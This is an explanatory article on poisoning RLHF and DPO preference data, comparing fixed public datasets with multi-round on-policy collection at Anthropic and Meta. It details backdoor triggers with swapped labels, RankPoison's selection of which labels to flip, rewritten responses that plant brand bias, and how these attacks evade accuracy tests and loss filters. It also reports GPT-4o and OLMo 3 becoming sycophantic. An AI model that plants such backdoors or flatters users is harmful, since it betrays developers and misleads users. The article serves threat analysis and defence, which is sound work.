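# Poisoning fixed preference datasets versus preference data collected from the current model over many rounds

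## How models learn from comparisons, and what poisoning them means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgements of its answers. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like the marked ones. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. In RLHF it usually means supplying false judgements so that the finished model does something its developer did not want.

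Most published poisoning experiments take a public file of judgements, corrupt part of it and train a model on it once. Such a file is a static dataset, which people collected earlier, usually on another model's responses, and nobody updates. Large developers often work in rounds instead. In each round they sample responses from the latest model, have people label them, and then update the model. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 as trained this way. A false judgement has different effects in the two setups because of how judgements change a model.

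### From a comparison to a score

The model in training is the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: the probability of each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. To turn labels into numbers, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$, and that people choose between two responses with probability

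$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap in score between the two responses. The wider the gap, the more reliably people pick the higher-scoring one. When the gap is 0, they pick each response half the time. They pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 2.

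Real labels are noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that trained labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and every labeller equally good, each labeller would pick the worse response about 16% of the time. Pairs are not equally hard, so this is only a rough guide. An error rate like that makes a malicious annotator's deliberate mislabels somewhat harder to detect.

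The developer then fits a reward model $r_\phi$, usually a copy of the language model with an output layer that produces a single number. Fitting minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response with the winning label and $y_l$ the other one. In words: the loss falls as the reward model scores the preferred response further above the rejected one.

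A label affects the reward model more when it contradicts the current scores. Suppose the model already scores an honest response 2 points above a misleading one. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each new label changes that gap. It is 0.12 for a correct label, which widens the gap, and 0.88 for a false label, which narrows it, so the false label has about seven times the effect. The honest response usually keeps the higher score anyway because there are many more correct labels.

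The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. A label can therefore directly favour a behaviour only on a mixed pair, in which exactly one of the two responses shows that behaviour. For example, if an attacker wants the model to recommend a certain product and both responses recommend it, no label on that pair can directly favour the recommendation.

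### From a score to a policy

The reward model does not write anything. A second stage of training changes the policy so that it earns higher scores:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

This objective raises the average score but penalises moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the standard algorithm. It samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, subtracts the penalty, and adjusts the policy to make the better-scoring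 responses more likely, then repeats the process with the updated policy.

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as their starting point:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Scores therefore multiply what the reference policy already does. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and suppose that poisoning adds 0.2 to the score of every response with the target behaviour, meaning whatever the attacker wants the trained model to do. The odds of that behaviour rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. A behaviour that clean training would have left at 1% ends up near 7%, and one that it would have left at one in a million ends up near seven in a million. Real training never reaches the exact solution, and neural networks generalise in ways the formula leaves out, but the dependence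 on the starting probability is worth keeping in mind.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the equation above for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. Since $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels when one subtracts one response's score from the other's. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

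$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

DPO trains the policy to increase the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference policy, by more than that of the rejected one. At the first step the policy equals the reference policy, so true and false labels carry the same weight. Later, the weight shifts towards pairs where the policy's ranking still disagrees with the label. DPO uses the responses in the dataset directly, whether or not the current policy would write them. This makes it convenient for fixed data, and Rafailov and colleagues remark that practitioners would like to reuse public preference datasets rather than gather their own.

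### Two things called on-policy

PPO is on-policy in the sense that its samples come from the current policy. A reward model scores those samples, and the developer may have frozen that model before PPO began. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank responses to 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. On-policy collection also requires people to put new labels on responses from the current policy, so a pipeline can use PPO without collecting preferences on-policy.

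Papers disagree about what "online" and "offline" mean. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, treats the reward model as part of the environment, which makes RLHF "online" and DPO "offline". Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, call training online only if it queries humans along the way, so PPO with a fixed reward model counts as offline. The second usage is more helpful for discussing poisoning, because a frozen reward model takes in no new false labels, however many fresh samples it scores, though it can keep applying the old ones. It can also go out of date as the policy changes. Xiong and colleagues cite an Anthropic measurement in which the KL divergence from the starting model passed 25 during PPO, so the policy was by then writing text that the starting model would almost never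 have produced.

The choice of algorithm also doesn't determine whether the preference data is fixed, because a developer can collect fresh human labels every round and train on them with DPO. Dong and colleagues run a similar loop, sampling responses from the updated policy at each iteration, but human labels were too expensive, so they used a preference model trained on open datasets to judge the responses. The same preference model therefore judges new responses in every iteration. Poison in those open datasets could affect every iteration through this judge, but a malicious annotator who arrived after it was trained would have nothing to label.

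Some training uses no preference labels. In one common form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to each prompt and a fixed rule scores them. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, point out that an attacker cannot target such a stage by poisoning preference labels, at least when one trusted party runs the training.

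### What poisoning is, and who does it

The poisoning rate is the share of comparisons that the attacker supplied or altered. Many of the experiments use the harmlessness part of a public Anthropic dataset, which has 42,537 comparisons, so a 0.5% rate means about 212 comparisons. The rate depends on which examples are counted in the total. When Sanderson and colleagues poison an earlier stage, supervised training on example answers, they calculate the rate from the 4,500 examples of refusals rather than all 24,500 examples, so their 2% is 90 examples, or less than 0.4% of the total. Training in rounds also makes the rate ambiguous, because an annotator who falsifies 5% of the labels in only one of ten equal rounds has falsified 0.5% of all the labels collected.

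The two main kinds of target behaviour are backdoors and untriggered biases. A backdoor appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, a word or phrase the attacker has chosen. The model behaves normally on other prompts, which makes the attack hard to notice. An untriggered bias appears without a trigger, as when a model favours one company's products whenever somebody asks for advice. For backdoors, researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of test prompts with the trigger added on which the trained model shows the target behaviour.

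Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, compare backdoor attacks, which add a trigger to the prompt and swap the preferred and rejected responses, with attacks that only swap the responses. The backdoor attacks needed far less poisoned data. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose honest annotators put a harmless response 2 points above a harmful one, and an attacker inverts 5% of all labels. The fitted gap shrinks from 2 to about 1.7, so the harmless response still scores higher. Now suppose the attacker's comparisons are the only ones that contain the trigger. Whatever the overall poisoning rate, every label on triggered prompts is inverted, and there are no honest labels to offset them. A reward model that detects the trigger will fit a gap of −2 on those prompts while keeping its ordinary gap elsewhere.

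Attackers also differ in what they can change. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The important difference here is in capabilities. An outsider who edits a published file can read all of it first, pick the most useful comparisons, rewrite prompts, and perhaps insert whole comparisons. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses attacks that add comparisons and leaves to later work attacks that can only flip existing labels.

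An annotator inside the pipeline can do less. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, consider one who writes prompts, receives two responses from the developer's model and chooses between them. This annotator cannot write the responses, and cannot label anything during PPO, when the reward model scores the responses. In practice, the annotator may not write the prompts either. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider backdoors less practical for this reason, and most of the InstructGPT prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

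Rando and Tramèr simulated an annotator by editing the Anthropic file rather than hiring one. They acknowledge that the file's responses did not come from the models they trained, and that their attack might behave differently with online collection. So although their scenario places the attacker inside the pipeline, their experiment uses data that an outsider could have produced by editing a file.

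### One comparison in both settings

For example, an attacker might want the model to recommend one phone manufacturer. For a prompt that asks which phone to buy, response A recommends that manufacturer and response B gives balanced advice.

In the static setting, another model wrote A and B some time ago, and an honest annotator preferred B. The attacker swaps the label, and a developer later downloads the file. DPO then raises the probability of A relative to B, even if the developer's own policy would almost never write A. With a reward model and PPO, the false label raises the score of text like A, but this can increase the policy's reward only when its own samples include such text. Nobody labels what the policy writes after training.

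With on-policy collection, a malicious annotator can't swap a label until the current policy has written both responses. The annotator needs a mixed pair, in which only one response names the manufacturer, and a policy that rarely names it may not produce such a pair in a whole day. When it does, the annotator marks the response with the name as better, and the developer updates the policy. In the loop that Dong and colleagues describe, new comparisons are added to the old ones, so the false label stays in the training data for later rounds. If the updated policy names the manufacturer more often, the malicious annotator sees more mixed pairs, but so do honest annotators, who can vote the other way.

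A single run on a fixed dataset therefore cannot show what an attacker can target when the current policy, rather than the attacker, writes the responses, or whether a false preference grows or fades over later rounds of fresh collection. Whether it grows or fades may well depend on whether the attacker corrupts labels in a single round (a one-time attacker) or corrupts a share of them in every round (a standing attacker).

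## How developers collect fresh comparisons over many rounds

Three papers from Anthropic and Meta, published between 2022 and 2024, describe multi-round collection in some detail but leave gaps. Dong and colleagues complained that outsiders could not fully access the data and training details behind Claude and Llama 2. The papers also describe old models. More recent reports show that Meta still collects human comparisons for its chat characters, while the developers of the open model OLMo 3 use other models to choose the better response.

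### Anthropic's three phases

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) explains how Anthropic trained an assistant with 52 billion parameters. A crowdworker types a message, sees two responses and picks one. The conversation continues from the chosen response and typically yields about four comparisons. Workers on the helpfulness task pick the more helpful and honest response. Workers on the harmlessness task try to provoke bad behaviour and pick the more harmful response, so anyone training a harmless model has to reverse those choices.

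In the first phase, called base, Anthropic had only a "context-distilled" model, which behaved much like a plain language model given some example dialogues with a good assistant. Anthropic trained a reward model on the comparisons from this phase and used it in the second phase for rejection sampling, in which the language model wrote several responses, usually 16, and workers saw the one the reward model scored highest. In the third phase, which Bai and colleagues call online, workers compared responses from models already trained with RLHF.

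Anthropic updated those policies roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each time, it mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, and trained new policies against those reward models. Every policy started from the context-distilled model, so one week's policy could affect the next only through the data. RLHF tends to make a model's responses less varied, so Anthropic deployed several policies at once to keep the comparisons diverse.

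Bai and colleagues made weekly updates because reward models became less reliable at high scores, where they had few training examples. To test whether fresher data helped, they trained two policies on equal amounts of helpfulness data. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the base phase, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three phases. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The result supports collecting comparisons on better models, but it does not isolate the effect of the online phase, which supplied only a third of the second policy's data. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the crowdworkers improved during the project.

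The final reward model predicted the workers' choices less accurately in later phases, agreeing with them on 74% of held-out comparisons from the base phase, 70% from the rejection sampling phase and 67% from the online phase. If good responses are harder to tell apart, a deliberately false label probably stands out less in later rounds.

When Anthropic reviewed its small workforce, about 20 workers had supplied roughly 80% of the data, an average of about 4% each. A single malicious worker in that group could therefore have poisoned a few percent of the data. Anthropic judged workers mainly on their writing rather than their labels, and its researchers agreed with workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

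### Which phases the public data comes from

The public version of these comparisons is called HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless"). Bai and colleagues give this breakdown by phase:

| Phase | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Base | Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Context-distilled model, with a reward model selecting the best of several responses | 52,000 | 2,000 |
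| Online | A series of RLHF policies | 22,000 | 0 |

About 95% of the harmlessness comparisons come from the base phase and none from the online phase. Many poisoning experiments use 42,537 comparisons, which matches the size of the base phase, so the responses in them most likely come from an early model that had not yet been through RLHF.

The helpfulness data covers all three phases, so a researcher could train on them one after another to imitate successive rounds. But Anthropic's models wrote the later responses, so the later comparisons would be the same whether or not the poison had changed the researcher's policy.

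### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta collected far more comparisons for Llama 2, gathering 1,418,091 in 14 weekly batches (*Llama 2*, 2023). Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses from different variants of the model, and rated how much better the chosen response was on a four-point scale. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions, so new labels arrived more often than new versions. Before each round of tuning, it collected comparisons of responses from the latest models to keep the reward model up to date. It also had the previous version write some of the responses, to check that the new one had not become worse.

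The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as Meta hired annotators and they became faster. An attacker who falsified 5% of only the first batch would have corrupted 278 comparisons, or 0.02% of the final total, compared with about 12,500, or 0.9%, for the same share of the last batch. But false labels in the first batch could have influenced what annotators saw during the next 13 weeks of collection.

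Meta trained each reward model on all of Meta's own comparisons relevant to that model's task, old and new. It also trained the safety reward model on Anthropic's public harmlessness comparisons, because it had seen no harm from keeping public data in the mixture. Someone who had corrupted the public dataset beforehand could therefore have influenced a multi-round pipeline without working as an annotator.

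One of Meta's rules would have removed the most obvious false safety labels. Meta collected tags showing which responses in its safety comparisons were safe, and it excluded every comparison in which the preferred response was unsafe and the other was safe. An attacker who controlled both the tags and the preference could have got around this rule by tagging the unsafe response as safe. In 18% of the safety comparisons that Meta kept, the preferred response was safe and the other was unsafe. In the other 82%, both responses were safe or both were unsafe, so only the 18% were mixed pairs for an attacker whose target behaviour was unsafe responses in general.

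As the models improved, annotators increasingly found the two responses about equally good. The reward models were least accurate on such close comparisons. On Meta's safety test set, the safety reward model's preference matched the annotators' 94.3% of the time when they called one response significantly better, and 55.3% of the time when they called it negligibly better or were unsure.

It is less clear which model each version started from. In a remark about sampling temperature, Meta describes every new RLHF version as starting from the base model. But for the last version, Meta first fine-tuned on high-scoring samples and then ran PPO on the result, so PPO did not start from the base model.

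Meta collected comparisons for Llama 3 over six rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how annotators conversed with several models and, at each turn, compared responses from two of them. The models could differ in their training data and methods, and some specialised in areas such as code. Meta trained only on comparisons where the annotator had rated one response "better" or "significantly better" than the other. It would therefore have used a malicious annotator's false label only if the annotator had given one of those two ratings.

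Llama 3's annotators could also edit the chosen response or ask the model to refine it, and training ranked the edited version above both originals. Unlike Rando and Tramèr's annotator, a malicious annotator who can edit responses can insert the target behaviour directly, without waiting for the policy to produce it.

In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data gathered so far, but ran DPO mainly on the latest batches. The reward model selected the best of 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and Meta used those responses as example answers in supervised training. An old false label could therefore drop out of DPO and still affect training through the reward model.

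### Human and model labels since 2025

Some pipelines, such as Dong and colleagues' loop, use models instead of human annotators for some or all of the labeling. Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to grade code for correctness and style, and kept only samples with perfect scores.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its OLMo 3 models, describes a method called delta learning, which pairs a response with a deliberately worse one. Its premise is that the gap in quality between the two matters more than how good either one is. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down OLMo 3's DPO data. In 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. A GPT model judged another 125,000, and the last 10,000 are multi-turn conversations built from synthetic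 text. The breakdown lists no human annotators. To poison this data, an attacker would have to influence the prompts, the models that write the responses or the judge.

Removing the annotators did not keep unwanted preferences out. In the same study, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO as before, and the rate stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. The bias came from how the developers built the pairs, without anyone planting it.

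Human labels remain central where no simple test can tell a good answer from a bad one. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta produced about one version a month from January 2024 to April 2025, with the public launch after the seventh. Trained annotators provide the main reward signal. Some chat with a character and judge its responses as they go, while others judge responses in logged conversations, including those of ordinary users. In the logged conversations, different people write the prompts and label the responses, which makes a backdoor harder to plant. Meta also limits each character to 3% of the sampled conversations.

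Collecting new data in every round did not prevent mistakes. Meta's reward model scored the twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user prompts, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. When Meta deployed that version, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues blame over-optimisation against the reward model, and Meta has since aimed to keep these win rates below 65%. Comparing win rates on the two sources of prompts might reveal a broad bias that entered through one of them, but a backdoor that appears only on rare prompts would hardly change either average.

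The table compares the five pipelines.

| | Anthropic | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | CharacterFlywheel | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the prompts | Crowdworkers | Annotators | Annotators | Users, internal testers and annotators | The developers draw them from several sources |
| Which models write the responses | Context-distilled model, then successive RLHF policies | Two variants, including recent versions | Two different models, newly deployed after each round | Policies from a set pool, some with rewriting prompts | Two Qwen3 models for the delta-learning pairs |
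| Who labels | Crowdworkers | Annotators | Annotators | Trained annotators | A fixed rule or a GPT judge |
| Comparisons | About 162,000 | 1,418,091 | Total undisclosed | A sample from millions of user chats, plus internal chats | 260,000 |
| Model refresh | Roughly weekly in the online phase | Five versions over the project | Six rounds, interval undisclosed | About monthly | None: a single DPO stage |
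| Old comparisons kept? | Yes | Yes, for the reward models | Yes for the reward model; DPO mainly uses the latest | Data accumulates, but Meta rebuilds the rejection-sampling set for each version | Not applicable |
| Starting checkpoint | Context-distilled model | Base model, according to one remark | Pre-trained model; undisclosed whether in every round | Llama 3.1 70B | Model after supervised training |

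### Ratings from deployed users

Users of a released model are a second source of fresh labels. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one response instead of comparing two, so an attacker does not need a mixed pair. The deployed model must still show the target behaviour at least occasionally, or the attacker has nothing to reward. Far more people can rate responses than can work as annotators, but one person's ratings will usually be a tiny share of the total unless that person automates many accounts.

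Meta gives these ratings a limited role in CharacterFlywheel. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict several kinds of user reaction, including emoji and written feedback. They used only two of these predictions, the chance of a thumbs-up and the chance that the user continues the conversation within ten minutes, to help select example responses for supervised training. Nie and colleagues found user reactions noisy even after heavy filtering and regard their use in reinforcement learning as an open problem.

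OpenAI gave user ratings a more direct role in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of its regular training signals and admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the update introduced an extra reward signal based on those ratings.

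OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI has not published the weights it gave each signal, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while the user-rating signal scores the flattering answer 1 point higher. If training adds the two signals and gives user ratings a weight of 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.3 points. At a weight of 0.8, the flattering answer leads by 0.3 points, even though no labels have changed.

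OpenAI's testing before release is also relevant to poisoning, because a trial is unlikely to expose a problem caused by a preference that its users share. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

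GPT-4o's sycophancy was not the result of a poisoning attack. The preference for agreeable answers presumably came from a great many sincere ratings, so the case is weak evidence of what a small group of malicious users could achieve. The ratings may not have been the main cause, since OpenAI also changed how it handled memory and fresher data in the same update and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so the case doesn't show whether the bias would have grown over further rounds.

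Written corrections in chat are another form of user feedback, and model judges may be poor at recognising their value. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise flawed responses with and without a user's feedback. With real user feedback, the larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases, compared with 70% without it. When the researchers gave a model judge pairs in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time. The 34% is uncertain, because human checks agreed only weakly with the automatic method that decided whether a problem had been fixed. In a more reliable test, where the researchers had planted the errors, the figure was 54.6%. A developer who used such a judge to screen out malicious feedback could discard many honest corrections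 too.

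## What experiments on fixed datasets allow the attacker to do

Every experiment that corrupts a finished preference dataset assumes the attacker can do certain things, such as change a prompt, write a response, or search the data for the comparisons where a false label would do the most damage. A hired annotator can do only some of these. A claim that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough therefore means little unless the reader knows what the attacker could do to those examples.

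The main experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and use models with at most 14 billion parameters. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) still uses the same basic design in one test, which poisons the public Anthropic comparisons and trains on them once.

### Adding a trigger and swapping the label

Rando and Tramèr wanted a backdoor that would make a safety-trained model comply with any harmful request containing a secret word. They picked random comparisons from Anthropic's harmlessness data, added the trigger to the end of each prompt, and swapped the preferred and rejected responses. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the preferred responses, trained reward models on the comparisons, and ran PPO. The supervised fine-tuning data therefore included some poisoned examples, although they report that the attack works without poisoning that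 stage.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr added the trigger to about 2,200 test comparisons and counted how often the harmless response still scored higher. Without poison, the 7B reward model ranked 73.3% of these comparisons correctly. Poisoning 0.5% of the training data cut this to 42.5%, and poisoning 5% cut it to 28.2%. At 10% it was hardly any lower. Reversing all of the unpoisoned model's rankings would give about 27%, so poisoning 0.5% of the data caused about two-thirds of the drop that a complete reversal would. On prompts without the trigger, accuracy stayed near 74% at every poisoning rate, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

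The policy was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr tested each trained policy on 224 prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. After one pass of PPO, the backdoor appeared only once they had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons. It was stronger at 10%, and the larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one.

Part of the gap between 0.5% and 5% probably comes from how often the trigger appears during PPO. Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the reward model's prompts for PPO, so the poisoning rate also determines how many of the policy's training prompts contain the trigger. At a rate of 0.5%, one prompt in 200 does. The policy must happen to write a harmful response to such a prompt before the reward model can reinforce it. If the developer used fresh prompts for PPO, the trigger might never appear in the policy's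 training.

Their test could also miss a partial success because it used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. A backdoor that raised the chance of a harmful response from 1% to 30% might not have changed the greedy answer, but a pipeline that samples responses for annotators would often show them the harmful response.

The 5% threshold depends on the setup. With two passes of PPO, 3% was enough, but the backdoor was weaker than at 5% with one pass, even though the policy had seen more triggered prompts. Rando and Tramèr therefore suggest that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of exposures. An attack that poisoned only prompts about murder also succeeded at 3%, but had limited effect on other harmful topics. PPO was resistant to small attacks, but it helped successful ones generalise, since supervised fine-tuning on the poisoned data without PPO did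 not produce a backdoor that worked on unfamiliar prompts.

An annotator who writes the prompts could add a trigger, but Rando and Tramèr added theirs after the responses had been generated, which is slightly unrealistic. In live collection, the trigger would already be in the prompt when the model responded, and an odd string of characters might change the response.

The choice of responses matters more. The file's responses most likely come from a model that had not been through RLHF, and in Rando and Tramèr's scenario an unaligned model also writes both responses. Such a model produces plenty of harmful responses for a malicious annotator to reward. A policy that had already been through several rounds of safety training would produce fewer.

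### Choosing which comparisons to corrupt

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, objected that annotators can typically change only the ranking, and that strange trigger words are easy to spot. Their attack, RankPoison, only swaps labels, but it lets the attacker search the whole dataset for the best ones to swap.

The target behaviour was longer answers, which cost more to generate. Wang and colleagues wanted the model to stay harmless so that nobody would notice the attack. They used a public safety dataset of about 330,000 comparisons and selected from it in three steps:

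1. Keep the comparisons in which the preferred response is shorter than the rejected one.
2. Score both responses with a clean reward model and drop the comparisons with a large gap, since reversing a clear safety judgement would visibly damage the model.
3. Of those left, flip the ones with the greatest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

A 7B LLaMA model trained on the original data gave answers averaging 63 tokens. When Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the dataset, chosen at random from the comparisons that had passed step 1, the average rose to 74. With RankPoison, it was 86. The RankPoison model wrote a longer answer than the clean model on 73% of test prompts, compared with 57% for random flips. A moderation model flagged 9.9% of the RankPoison model's answers as harmful, compared with 13.7% after random flips and 7.4% for the clean model. Skipping step 2 raised the average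 length to 116 tokens, but also raised the share of answers flagged as harmful to 16.7%.

Wang and colleagues also tried a backdoor that needed no change to the prompts. They used an ordinary question word as the trigger and flipped labels only for prompts that already contained it. The attacked model wrote longer answers than the clean model on 70% of prompts with the word and 54% of prompts without it, so the backdoor's effect was only partly limited to prompts containing the trigger.

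A single annotator could not carry out this search, because RankPoison examines all 330,000 comparisons before choosing the 5%, about 16,500, to flip. A worker who supplied 4% of the data, the average share among Anthropic's 20 busiest workers, would handle 13,200 comparisons. Flipping the 5% of those most useful to the attack would corrupt 660, or 0.2% of the dataset. At 1%, the lowest rate that Wang and colleagues tested, RankPoison already had no advantage over random flips. They acknowledge that full access is a worst case and suggest that later studies restrict the attacker to a small part of the data.

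However, the worker would not need the developer's reward model. Wang and colleagues replaced the clean reward model in step 2 with a public moderation model, and the attack worked about as well. An annotator could probably make a similar judgement by reading the two responses.

Pathmanathan and colleagues found a larger benefit from selecting which comparisons to poison. They trained a clean DPO model on all the harmlessness data and ranked the comparisons by how strongly this model favoured the preferred response. They then added a trigger to the prompts of the top-ranked comparisons and swapped their labels. GPT-4 rated how harmful the resulting model's answers were, from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table gives the ratings for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data.

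| Poisoning rate | Comparisons picked at random | Comparisons picked by the clean model's ranking |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning a selected 0.5% of the comparisons did as much damage as poisoning a random 4%, but only after all five passes. After two passes, the ratings at 0.5% were 2.09 with selection and 1.99 with random choice.

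Most of the apparent difference in how easily DPO and PPO can be poisoned seems to come from how the poisoned comparisons were selected rather than from the algorithm. In their abstract, Pathmanathan and colleagues contrast 0.5% poisoning for DPO with at least 4% for PPO, which makes DPO look far easier to poison. The PPO figure comes from Rando and Tramèr, who mostly poisoned comparisons at random. When Pathmanathan and colleagues ran both algorithms with 10% random poisoning, they got similar results.

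Choosing which examples to poison may still help the attacker more against DPO than against PPO. Rando and Tramèr tried poisoning only the conversations with the widest gap in harmfulness and saw little overall benefit. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO is more robust because the attack has to survive two stages of training. The two teams also trained for different numbers of passes over the data, so their results do not establish whether selection helps more against DPO.

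The best comparisons to poison also depended on the model. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their top 0.5% of comparisons, versus about 0.5% expected by chance. Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. An attacker who wants to select comparisons this way needs a close copy of the target model as well as the full dataset. With on-policy collection, the policy changes between rounds, and the comparisons don't exist until it generates the responses. An annotator has to choose each label as the comparison comes up, without knowing whether a more useful one will appear later.

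Poison can be easier to filter out when the attacker selects which comparisons to corrupt. In the published version of their paper, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025), Pathmanathan and colleagues report that discarding the 10% of comparisons with the lowest training loss removed about 60% of the selected poison but missed most of the poison placed at random. Discarding the comparisons with the highest loss missed most of both.

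Without a trigger, the attack was impractical even when the attacker selected which comparisons to poison. On Mistral 7B, poisoning a selected 25% of the comparisons had about the same effect as poisoning a random 50%, but a single annotator is unlikely to supply a quarter of the data.

### Writing the responses

Untriggered attacks become much easier if the attacker can write the responses. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) considered an outsider who adds new comparisons to a public dataset to make a model mention a chosen subject favourably or unfavourably. The six subjects were companies, groups and causes, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. Google's PaLM 2 rewrote preferred responses to mention the subject, and most of the added comparisons labelled the rewrite as better than the response people had rejected. The rest trained the reward model to give lower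 scores to mentions with the opposite sentiment to the one the attacker wanted.

Baumgärtner and colleagues added 2,000 poisoned comparisons to about 44,000 from Anthropic's helpfulness data, a rate of 4.6%. They added 3,500, or 1%, to the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which has about 349,000 comparisons based on votes on Reddit replies. The developer in their scenario also fine-tunes the policy on the preferred responses. The preferred responses from the added comparisons made up 2.3% of the fine-tuning examples from the Anthropic data and 5.1% of those from Reddit.

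On the Anthropic data, the poisoned reward models scored the rewrite above the response people had preferred 88% of the time, compared with 22% for clean reward models. On the Reddit data, the figures were 90% and 65%. These attacks probably worked at such low poisoning rates because few honest comparisons mention Coca-Cola or Pfizer. The attacker therefore supplied nearly all the labels on the subject, much as a backdoor attacker supplies all the labels on triggered prompts.

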